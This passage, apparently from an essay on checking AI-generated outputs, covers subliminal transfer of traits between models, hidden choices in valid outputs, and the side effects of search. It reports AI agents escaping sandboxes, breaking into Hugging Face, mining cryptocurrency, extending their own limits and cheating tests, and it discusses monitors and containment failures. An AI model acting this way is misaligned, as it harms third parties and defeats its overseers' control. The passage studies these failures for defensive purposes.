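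This account also explains why teacher and student usually have to be related, since an unrelated model may represent wolves by a different direction. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and they argued from theory that the two models need the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues have since found that a preference can pass without shared starting weights, but the effect is usually tiny. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the trained students showed a stronger preference than every student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

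The effect is also fragile. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues tested the student without the standard opening instruction used in its training. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA, a training method that leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, so Nief and colleagues go too far when they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. Still, anyone trying to pass on a preference this way would have to get many settings right.

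A teacher model can pass on more than preferences to a student. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another student learned to cheat at chess and tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Both students, however, learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text, which contain far more information than the numbers it wrote. A third experiment used only the teacher's written output. The teacher had learned to count letters and then answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

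The teacher doesn't have to write anything. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the research paper behind the lecture notes, has a model select examples from an existing collection of ordinary training data. Training on the selected examples could make another model reply in a language that appears in none of them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that examples selected this way from the Tulu 2.5 data set made several models more likely to change their answers to factual questions to suit a user's beliefs. The effect came entirely from the selection, and here the models did not need to share starting weights.

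Better filters may not solve this. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests methods that estimate which training examples caused a behaviour, and finds that they don't reliably remove the effect. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* offers a way to detect hidden effects in a data set as a whole.

### Small choices across many projects

Other small biases can add up without any training. Suppose a network writes software for many companies, and each project could use either of two free date-handling libraries. Both meet every specification, and the network picks library A 55% of the time. A company with ten projects would never notice. Across a million projects, about 550,000 would use A, 100,000 more than would use B, and a flaw in A would affect all 550,000.

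No single project violates its specification, so checking each one separately can't reveal the tilt. The tilt is a property of the whole collection, like a limit on average response time. Someone who could see all the projects and knew what to count could easily detect it. In a random sample of 1,000, about 550 would use A, which is three times the deviation from an even split that chance would usually produce. But the companies have no reason to share their code, and nobody can count every choice that might matter.

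### Problems that go unsolved

A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, but soundness does not determine which problems get a proof. Suppose a company asks a network to prove that 20 programs are free of memory errors, and it returns 17 valid proofs. Each of the other three programs may contain an error, have a proof that is too hard to find, or be one that the network could have proved safe but didn't. The checker cannot distinguish these cases because it has no proof to check.

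Missing proofs, like wrongly rejected ones, reduce coverage but don't affect soundness. The loss matters more if it follows a pattern. If the three programs all came from one supplier, the company might drop that supplier, even though every proof it received was correct. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations of answered and unanswered requests among the 20, so which requests go unanswered can carry as much information as the colouring of the 20-piece graph.

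Using several generators helps more with this problem than with any other in this section. The company needs only one network to find each proof, which is why the nine vericoding models together solved more tasks than the best of them did alone. If a second network proves a program safe after the first has failed, the company no longer needs to know why the first one failed. This doesn't help with problems that no available network solves.

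### Demanding one particular output

The most direct way to take the choice away from the generator is to specify a *canonical* output, a single output picked out by a rule. For the primes, the rule could be "the smallest". The network must then return 1009, with a factor of each number from 1000 to 1008 to show that none is prime. For the graph, the user can number the vertices and require the lowest-numbered vertex in each piece to be red. That leaves one colouring, which is no harder to find or check than any other.

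For other problems, it is much harder to check that a solution is the canonical one. In the *satisfiability problem*, the task is to find true-or-false values for a list of variables that make a formula true. Anyone can check a solution by putting the values into the formula. The canonical solution could be the one that comes first when false counts as 0 and true as 1. But checking that it is first means ruling out every earlier combination, and with 100 variables there can be more than 10³⁰ of them.

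A cleverer rule for picking one solution probably wouldn't help. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) consider every possible rule and let the checker question an untrusted prover. Satisfiability is one of a large group of hard problems called NP-complete. If a fast checker could confirm the solution the rule picks for any of these problems in a fixed number of rounds of questions, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes that seem to get harder at each level, and after the collapse everything above the third level would be no harder than the third. Goldwasser and colleagues consider that unlikely.

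For some problems with many solutions, a prover can convince a checker that its answer is the canonical one, such as the first in dictionary order. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. To show that a relabelling is the first in dictionary order, the prover has to show that certain other pairs of graphs are not isomorphic. The checker tests this by secretly choosing one graph from a pair, shuffling its labels and asking the prover which graph it was. If the two are isomorphic, the prover can only guess, and it will soon guess wrong as the checker repeats the test. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) adds that for some easier problems, checking that an answer is canonical takes less time than finding any answer without help.

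Even with these methods, a dishonest prover can choose to make the checker stop without a solution, though it can't get a different one accepted.

Paul Christiano's 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* addresses the same difficulty by imagining a hostile genie in a bottle. A proof from the genie could be valid and still contain a message designed to manipulate whoever reads it. Christiano therefore has a filter check the proof and release only the verdict, always after exactly ten minutes so that the timing can't carry a message either. To get the proof itself, he asks a series of genies whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Once he has a length, he asks whether a proof of that length starts with 0, and continues one digit at a time. The answers give the shortest proof the genies can find or, if there are several of that length, the first in lexicographic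 order.

Only a "yes" has to come with a proof, so a false "no" can go undetected. The same weakness would let a network steer a search for a prime. Suppose the user keeps halving the range from 1000 to 1100, asking for any prime in the lower half and moving to the upper half if the network finds none. The search ends at 1009 if the network answers honestly, but three false reports of failure could make it end at 1049. Christiano meant to prevent false failures by punishing every genie that failed. Readers objected that the genies might still coordinate without contact by predicting one another's choices. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

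### Random choice, stated goals and other networks

The user can also choose among the valid outputs at random. After the network has coloured the 20-piece graph, the user can toss a coin for each piece and swap its colours on heads. Every valid colouring is then equally likely, whatever the network proposed, so the network no longer controls any of the 20 bits. This takes little computation and requires no understanding of the network, but it works only where there is a simple way to turn one acceptable output into any other.

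McIver and Morgan point out that a specification requiring a fair coin toss is stricter than one that allows either result, since only a program that produces each result half the time can meet it. The program "set v to h" does not meet it. But a checker that sees a single 0 can't tell whether it came from a fair coin, so the coin must be tossed outside the generator.

Collecting many accepted outputs from the network and picking one at random doesn't remove the network's bias either. The network that arranged 8,052 seats proposed two enormous rows three times as often as 66 rows of 122, and a random pick from its accepted proposals would keep those odds. To remove the bias, the organiser would have to pick at random from all eleven acceptable layouts, including any the network never proposed. In this case that would make things worse, because it would also remove the network's useful tendency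 to propose the 66 rows, which the organiser would then get only once in eleven tries instead of once in four.

When some outputs are better than others, people can state a goal for choosing among them. The organiser could ask for the number of rows and the number of seats per row to be as close to each other as possible. Only 66 and 122 meet that condition, and the checker can confirm this by showing that no number from 67 to 89 divides 8052. Some older programs that write code by symbolic search use a written ranking rule like this to choose among candidates. A stated goal is a stricter specification, so it can also be wrong, and proving that an output is the best possible can be much harder than proving that it is acceptable.

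For goals that nobody can write down precisely, such as elegance, people may ask another neural network to judge, and the judge's preferences then affect the result. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student network write made-up syllables or numbers and trained it on scores from a judge that favoured one animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, although the student saw only its own text and the scores. The shifts were small; in an example Kim and Choi give for scale, the relative odds of two animals' names change by about 7%. They detected no transfer from judges from a different model family.

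Using several model families therefore seems sensible for judges as well as generators. It won't remove biases the families share, and the experiments on selected data show that some effects transfer between families.

### When the choice is harmless

Often none of these remedies is needed, because nobody is affected by which acceptable output they get. A programmer who needs a prime only as the size of a lookup table can use any of the 16. But if the programmer needs a large prime for a secret key, anyone who can predict the network's choice can break the key. The specification may be the same in both cases, so the programmer has to consider what the number is for.

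A proof can contain a huge number of free choices and still be harmless. The choices in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could encode millions of bits, but someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true needs just the checker's verdict. The choices could matter if a company used the proof to train its next model, especially if that model shared starting weights with the one that wrote the proof. Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers, so a proof checker's approval doesn't guarantee that a proof is safe to train on.

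## Side effects of running candidates and using tools during the search

People may not care which valid proof a network chose, but they can't ignore what it did to their computers during the search. A search may write files, install software and contact other machines for days before the checker receives any output. Premise 3, that the generator affects the world only through accepted outputs, holds only if no such change outlasts or escapes the search.

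### Where a search can change things

Suppose a user wants a program that corrects misspelled addresses, and has some test inputs and a file of correct results. A common way to find one is a *generate-and-test loop*:

```
repeat:
    candidate = propose(task, notes)
    output    = run(candidate, test_inputs)
    score     = compare(output, correct_results)
    if score is perfect: return candidate
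    notes     = notes + output
```

Every step except the return can change something outside the network. While proposing a candidate, a modern network often uses tools to look up documentation, install a library or try out commands, and this can alter the machine before any candidate exists. The next step runs the candidate, and a faulty one might overwrite the user's real address book. The comparison often takes place on the same machine, so the candidate may already have changed the file of correct results or the comparing program. Discarding a candidate doesn't remove the files it wrote or stop the programs it launched, so the next candidate starts on a machine that earlier ones have altered.

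The score arrives only after the candidate has run, too late to save the address book.

Failed attempts therefore matter here, although they didn't matter for correctness. Let p(A) again be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and let h be the chance that an attempt does harm outside the search. If the attempts are independent, the search needs 1/p(A) of them on average, so the expected number of harmful attempts is

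h / p(A).

Suppose h, the chance that an attempt causes a harmful side effect, is one in 100,000. On an easy task, where one attempt in ten passes, the expected number of harmful side effects is 0.0001. On a task where one attempt in a million passes, it is 10. If the task has no solution, the loop runs until somebody stops it. A stricter checker can increase the risk because more candidates may have to run before one passes. Philipp's rule that rejecting a correct certificate never compromises soundness still holds, but here each rejection leads to another run.

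A checker doesn't have to run a candidate that it can treat as data. In the request to factor 8051, the candidate was a pair of numbers, and the checker only had to multiply them. A test suite has to run the candidate, which can cause side effects.

### Compiling a proof file runs code

Checking a proof may also have side effects, even though a kernel only has to read the proof's steps. When Buzzard received Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a *sandbox*, which limits the files, programs and networks that code can reach, before compiling it. Xena explains that he did this because AI-generated code could in theory delete all your files.

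A Lean file can contain programs as well as proof steps. Some of these programs search for steps, and Lean has to run them to get the proof. A file can also make Lean run an ordinary program while processing it. Any of these programs could delete the user's files, and the kernel would still correctly accept a valid proof from the same file.

The danger comes from translating the file, not from checking the plain data that results. Lean's `lake check` command does both and runs entirely inside a sandbox. According to de Moura, turning the sandbox off requires the flag `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.

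This protects the person who checks the final proof. But the network may have compiled thousands of failed drafts before it found that proof, and each draft could have run code on the machine used for the search.

Python has a similar problem because importing a module runs code in it. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for research groups, points this out, and the system's sandbox is therefore active from the first import, before the tests begin.

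### Deleted targets, a full disk and diverted processors

Searches had damaging side effects before language models wrote any code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories about programs that researchers bred by changing candidates and keeping the ones with the best scores. In one experiment, the score measured how close a program's output came to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs scored perfectly, though they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scorer gave full marks when there was no target. The other candidates were scored against the same files, so they got perfect scores too.

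In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg, the program that repaired bugs by deleting features, produced candidates that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. These searches did not understand files or limits. The losses were small, and the researchers eventually fixed each problem by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour.

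*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes Sakana AI's system of the same name, which uses language models to plan and run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. In one run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in. In another, it saved its progress at every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster.

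Its freedom also had benefits. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder for one set of experiments, and the system fixed this in every successful run. A rule against all unrequested changes would have prevented the fix.

*Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, an agent that Alibaba researchers trained to program and use tools. During training, the company's firewall issued alerts because the training servers seemed to be probing internal systems and mining cryptocurrency. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. They then compared the times of the alerts with the training logs and found that the agent had started the code responsible. In one case, it had also opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company.

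None of this was requested in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks. The mining used processors meant for training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. *Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects", but they did not help with the tasks, so it is unclear what goal they served. The first warning came from the firewall, and the training scores had given no sign of a problem.

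A search can have harmful side effects even when its output is scored correctly. In a November 2026 experiment from *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, agents earned rewards for verified work done with online resources, and in some runs their permission to use those resources was restricted. Training increased the amount of verified work, but in the restricted runs it also sharply increased profitable violations. Some of the extra work was real but used resources the agents had no right to use. Someone who checked only the work would have concluded that training had just made the agents better.

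*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more surprises from across machine learning, most of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. Collections like this show what can happen, but not how often, because few people write up a search in which nothing strange happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text called a flag. The agents were meant to be isolated from the internet, but they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

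An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped their test environment and that hundreds took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

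OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The agents were looking for answers to the test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

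A correct answer would have revealed none of this. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so an agent could pass by solving the task or by finding the flag some other way. Most of the agents involved had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read a public description of ExploitGym, according to which the scorer also checks whether an agent exploited the intended weakness. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had an answer that would have passed.

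Early coverage, such as *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), reported that the stolen information raised the models' scores. OpenAI later investigated and found that it did not.

The agents believed they would be checked on their method as well as the flag, and this belief led them to do more damage. Such a check would be a better test of hacking skill, but the agents' behavior suggests that a better specification would not have solved the problem.

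Hard tasks were also overrepresented in the incident, as h / p(A) would suggest. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly answered 198 of the tasks (22% of the total), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The formula assumes that h stays constant across attempts, which was too optimistic here, since OpenAI found that some agents tried increasingly risky methods as they put in more effort.

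Not all of them did. Some agents read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something wrong, and refused to join in.

### What OpenAI changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Some of its strongest safeguards, including systems that monitor a model's written reasoning, were not running during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

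In August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for any work that runs AI-written code, more barriers between that work and the internet, and continuous tests of both. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

On 20 September, an agent being tested on searching for information got around the new restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The agent did far less damage this time, but OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had also failed.

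OpenAI has since moved this training to an environment with no live internet connection. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models still found ways through. OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model.

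Anthropic has had this problem too. Booth recounts that the company learned its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher.

### Checking or restricting a candidate before it runs

The most direct defence is to examine a program before running it. *OpenAI4S* (2026) describes a system for AI-run science whose filter checks code for known dangerous patterns. The system refuses code that matches and runs the rest. Users can add a language model as a second reviewer, but if that model is unavailable, the code runs anyway. A filter like this stops familiar mistakes, but a capable generator can write harmful code that matches no pattern.

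A proof offers much better protection. Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that it uses memory safely, and one could require a similar proof about files and network connections for every candidate. But the neural network would then have to write a proof for each draft before running it, including the many that don't work.

*Effect types* make simple proofs of this kind automatic. In some programming languages, the type of a function states what the function may do besides return a result:

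```
factor1 : Number → (Number, Number)
factor2 : Number → Files (Number, Number)
```

Only the second function may use files. If the code of `factor1` tries to delete a photograph, the compiler rejects it. The user can then run any version of `factor1` without reading it, as long as the compiler is right and the code doesn't use one of the special commands many such languages have for getting around the rule. The type usually doesn't limit time or memory, so `factor1` could still freeze the computer. It also doesn't restrict the tools the network uses before it writes `factor1`.

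*Capabilities* can restrict both. A capability is an unforgeable token that a program needs to use a particular resource. A program that holds only the capability for an empty folder can't refer to the user's photographs, so it can't delete them. But a capability for a service gives access to everything that service can do. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was not truly sealed off, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software.

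### Isolated machines and undo

People can also run a candidate without restrictions on a machine that contains nothing of value. If every attempt starts on a fresh copy of the machine, which the user deletes afterwards, one attempt can't affect the next. In the experiment with the deleted targets, the program that deleted them would then have improved only its own score.

Putting the scorer on another machine would have stopped even that, because the candidate's machine would send its output across and the candidate could never reach the target files. If both have to share a machine, the user can at least lock the scoring files. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do machine-learning research, lets one of its agents read and run its scoring files but not change them, and also blocks the commands that would lift the restriction.

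Resource limits address most of the problems seen in The AI Scientist. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that can adjust their own time limits, up to a maximum they can't change. Storage also has a hard limit, and the system checks each requested software package for signs of fraud, such as a slight misspelling of a well-known package's name.

Those agents run studies with human participants, however, and a sandbox can't contain the effects on participants. The AI Scientist needs access to a database of research papers. Many useful searches need outside resources, and any connection that provides them may also allow side effects outside the sandbox.

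A search can work on real files if its changes can be undone. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a prototype that copies the project folder before a command runs and restores it if the command fails. It recovered from all 20 failures the researchers deliberately caused. Copying a 250 MB folder was the main reason that installing a software package took 6.51 seconds with the prototype, compared with 4.69 without it. But undo restores only what the system copied. It can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again, and it helps only if someone or something notices the damage.

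### Proving that the barrier works

The software that enforces isolation can have bugs too. Khlaaf calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure". The strongest remedy is to prove that software correct, as the developers of the seL4 kernel did. seL4 controls access through capabilities, and its proofs establish that a program can't use memory or devices for which it holds no capability. This guarantee applies to every program, including one that a network generates and that is designed to escape the sandbox.

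The kernel's isolation proofs depend on the processor behaving as modeled and on whoever sets up the system handing out the right capabilities. They don't cover timing leaks or the much larger services that run on top of the kernel, such as databases and package managers. If two sandboxes can both use one of those services, their separation depends on that service as well.

### A specification for the whole run

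The user can also extend the specification from the output to everything the search does. Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be all the effects of a search, including those of rejected attempts, and let P(x) be the set of effects that the user permits for task x. The requirement is then

S(x, y), and eᵢ is in P(x) for every i from 1 to n.

Only the first part can wait until the search ends. The second requires a barrier between the generator and the world, such as a sandbox, that tests each effect before it happens. Premise 3 then becomes another case of premises 1 and 2, because the barrier has to be sound and P(x) has to exclude everything harmful.

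Writing P(x) is difficult. "Change nothing" is too strict, since even a harmless search writes temporary files and uses electricity, and The AI Scientist had to create a missing folder. A list of permitted actions can let through a harmful combination. For example, a search may need to read a customer file and request pages from a website, which are each harmless alone. But the agent could leak the file's contents by encoding them in the order of its page requests, as the network in the previous section hid a PIN in four primes.

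### Is containment a separate problem?

Defenders of checking can answer that these side effects are a matter for security engineers. If a sandbox blocks every forbidden effect, it does so whatever the generator is like, so nobody needs to understand the network to contain it. This argument has the same form as the argument for a sound checker and is equally valid.

Running the search on machines with no outside connection also works well for some tasks. A network that searches for a proof of a fixed theorem needs Lean, a library and a lot of computing power, all of which fit on such machines. Only the proof has to leave, as plain data. Khlaaf points out that nuclear plants often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet, and AI companies could do the same for more of their work.

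Containment is weaker when the search needs access to the outside world, because the barrier is far more software than a proof kernel and has to hold against the same capable generator. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes its models find, but that nobody can patch everything "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thinks people should prepare for a world where even the best containment isn't good enough.

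If a barrier has holes, the danger depends on how likely the generator is to look for them. OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. To account for this, OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task looks impossible, and the first stage of its monitoring inspects their internal activity. OpenAI is one of the companies with the most experience of this problem, and it has chosen not to rely on containment alone, though that doesn't prove that containment alone must fail.

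The damage from a flaw in a sandbox is also harder to undo than the damage from a flaw in a proof checker's kernel. Once the kernel is repaired, people can use it to recheck old proofs. Hugging Face can replace stolen credentials, but it can't take back the private data that the agents copied.

Even for mathematics, people have to choose the safer arrangement. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, July 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model whose work had led to the disproof of a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI had paused its use because it kept taking actions that nobody had asked for. The company then replayed some of these episodes with better monitoring, which caught considerably more of them. In one episode that the better monitoring still missed, according to OpenAI, the model found that something it had been using was gone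 and began connecting to its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. A search for a disproof needs none of those machines, but the model could reach them because OpenAI was also using it for other work.

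## Which tasks can have a checker

Containing a search is of little use if nobody can test what it finds. Premise 4 requires a sound checker for a specification that covers what matters. Some tasks have an exact specification but no known quick way to confirm an answer, and many more have no exact specification.

### Why "none exists" is harder to check

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the witness's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Satisfiability belongs to NP because a list of values that makes the formula true is a witness for "yes".

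A "no" needs a different kind of witness. Suppose a formula sets three conditions on a and b:

- a is true or b is true
- a is true or b is false
- a is false

Whichever value b has, the first two conditions require a to be true, which contradicts the third. This step, called *resolution*, merges two conditions that disagree about one variable and drops that variable. Mehlhorn gives a resolution proof as the witness that a formula has no solution.

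Such proofs can be extremely long. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Stronger rules give short proofs of this fact, but nobody knows a set of rules that gives every unsolvable formula a short proof, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Many claims that people want from AI have this form, such as "no input crashes this program" or "no attacker can read this message". A generator that finds an attack can show it, but one that reports finding none may need to give a very long proof before anyone should believe it.

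McConnell and colleagues see no reason to insist on short witnesses, since people have certified optimal solutions to some very hard problems. A task may also lack a witness only because nobody has thought of one yet. A graph is three-connected if it stays in one piece when you remove any two vertices. In 2010 there were fast programs that tested for this, but the best certifying programs were much slower. Jens Schmidt later found a certifying method that was as fast.

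### Checking with random questions

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan studied how to check ordinary programs, which return an answer without a witness. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows that this can work. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of A and B, where all three are n-by-n tables of 0s and 1s and the arithmetic is modulo 2. The checker picks a random column x of 0s and 1s and tests whether

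A(Bx) = Cx.

This takes about n² steps, while the schoolbook method of multiplying two tables takes about n³. If C is wrong, some row z of AB − C contains a 1, say in position k. The test catches the mistake whenever z · x = 1. Whatever the other entries of x are, exactly one of the two possible values in position k makes z · x equal 1. Each test therefore catches a wrong C at least half the time, and 20 tests miss it at most about once in a million. These bounds hold for any generator that can't predict x.

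Without further help, checking a bare yes-or-no answer takes about as long as solving the problem. As McConnell and colleagues point out, if a checker could quickly confirm a "yes" or "no" on its own, people could find the answer just as quickly by running the checker on both. Blum and Kannan's checkers get help by running the program on other inputs.

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover answers random questions from a weaker checker. The prover can even convince the checker that a formula has no solution. The checker first turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula and 0 for all others. The prover must then show that the polynomial adds up to 0 over all 2ⁿ true-or-false combinations of its n variables.

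The prover sends g(X), which is the sum with the first variable left as X. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 0, picks a random number r, and asks the prover to justify g(r), which is a similar claim with one variable fewer. If the original claim was false, the prover must have sent a false g to pass the check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the prover almost certainly has another false claim to defend. After n rounds no variables remain, and the checker can compute the value itself. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

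Adi Shamir extended this idea to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes, a result known as IP = PSPACE. However, the prover may need far more computing power than any real network has. Related methods reduce the checker's work further. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), any proof has a somewhat longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Working tools have begun to use interaction too, including *iSMC* (2026), which verifies systems with a finite number of states.

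These results assume that someone has defined the computation mathematically. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations that also consult a human expert or the web. No interactive proof works efficiently for all of these. For example, if a result depends on all 1,000 of an expert's answers, the checker has to confirm each one.

Chen and colleagues show that far fewer checks are enough if the result is *robust*, meaning it stays the same when a small share of the answers change. Suppose the result can be wrong only if at least 5% of the recorded answers are wrong. Then, if the result is wrong, the chance that 100 random checks find no wrong answer is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But a long legal contract, one of their motivating examples, is often not robust, because a single bad clause can ruin the client. Asking several lawyers about each clause would reduce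 careless mistakes, but someone would still have to look at every clause.

An older proposal, called debate, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid debate because it assumes that the systems are equally able and that one is truthful.

### Programs designed to be verified

People often cite Rice's theorem (1953) as a reason software can't have general checkers. Suppose a program could decide, for every other program, whether it ever prints a customer's PIN. Someone could take any program P, suppress its output, and add a last line that prints the PIN. The new program prints the PIN if and only if P stops, so deciding whether it prints the PIN would also decide whether P stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. Rice proved the same for any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have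 it or none do.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program without help. It allows a sound checker that rejects some good programs. Omohundro therefore replies that people don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design programs to be verified. The Rust language already works this way. Its compiler guarantees that ordinary Rust code has no memory errors, but it also rejects some harmless code, which the programmer then has to rewrite. An AI generator can easily do this rewriting. Omohundro's answer is convincing for new software but doesn't help much with the software that people already run, or with the neural network itself.

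McConnell and colleagues prove a more general result. Every program that always stops and has a formal proof of correctness can become a certifying program that is at most a constant factor slower. Its witness has three parts:

1. the program's text
2. the proof that the program is correct
3. a full record of its computation on this input

The checker verifies the proof and replays the record. Together, these show that the answer is right.

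McConnell and colleagues admit that this method is impractical. People want certifying programs mainly when they can't prove a program correct, but this method requires such a proof first. Its checker also repeats the whole computation. Mehlhorn says he still feels the theorem ought to be false, although he could prove it for every definition he tried.

Nobody has proved that a large language model answers questions correctly, so the theorem doesn't make its answers checkable. But the theorem applies to a program that the model writes if the model also proves that program correct, as in vericoding.

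The theorem also has an exception for tasks that come with a promise about the input. Suppose the task is to report the result of a program that is guaranteed to stop. An algorithm can do this by running the program. But McConnell and colleagues also require a certifying algorithm to stop on inputs that break the promise, and they prove that no algorithm for this task can meet that requirement.

### Networks that prove their own answers

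A network can also learn to supply witnesses. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The witness was a pair of multipliers, like −9 and 47 in the earlier example.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
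| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The network in the first row is the most accurate, but its user can't tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. In the last row, the user can tell which 96% of the answers are certain to be right. Another 2.6% are right but lack a valid proof, so the user has to ask again or do without a verified answer.

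Amit and colleagues leave open which tasks people can check in this way, and they had to train a separate network for each task. Their use of rewards for accepted proofs has had more influence. They regard the now common training of language models on "verifiable rewards" as a version of their method. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

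People wrote the checker for this experiment by hand and proved it sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, which could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a checker. But a trained verifier is itself an opaque network, so people have to measure its reliability instead of proving it.

### Most software has no specification

*Specifications Don't Exist* is an essay from Galois, a company that does contract research on secure software. In it, aliens will spare humanity in return for a formally verified version of the compiler GCC. Producing one would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it, because Leroy has already verified a compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could say exactly what they were asking for.

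According to the essay, compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are unusual because each has a clear boundary, a fairly simple mathematical description that its users agree on, and a purpose that changes little when the code changes. Other systems have too many partial descriptions. Clients have given the company Galois a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of requirements, and when Galois found that a system contradicted its documents, clients often replied that the difference didn't matter.

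It is hard to check whether a PDF file is valid, even though the format has a published standard and billions of examples. Users blame the reader when a document won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each in its own way. A team at Galois spent several years trying to formalise the format, but the result neither described what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. The team could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad.

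The essay predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." The proofs about 123 libraries from 2026 partly support this prediction. Anthropic and Theorem lacked specifications for the libraries, so they proved only that the programs don't crash. Similarly, a browser could have a checker for memory errors, even though nobody can specify everything a browser should do. Premise 4 would then hold for that narrow property, but premise 2 would fail for the browser.

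### Proofs about the physical world

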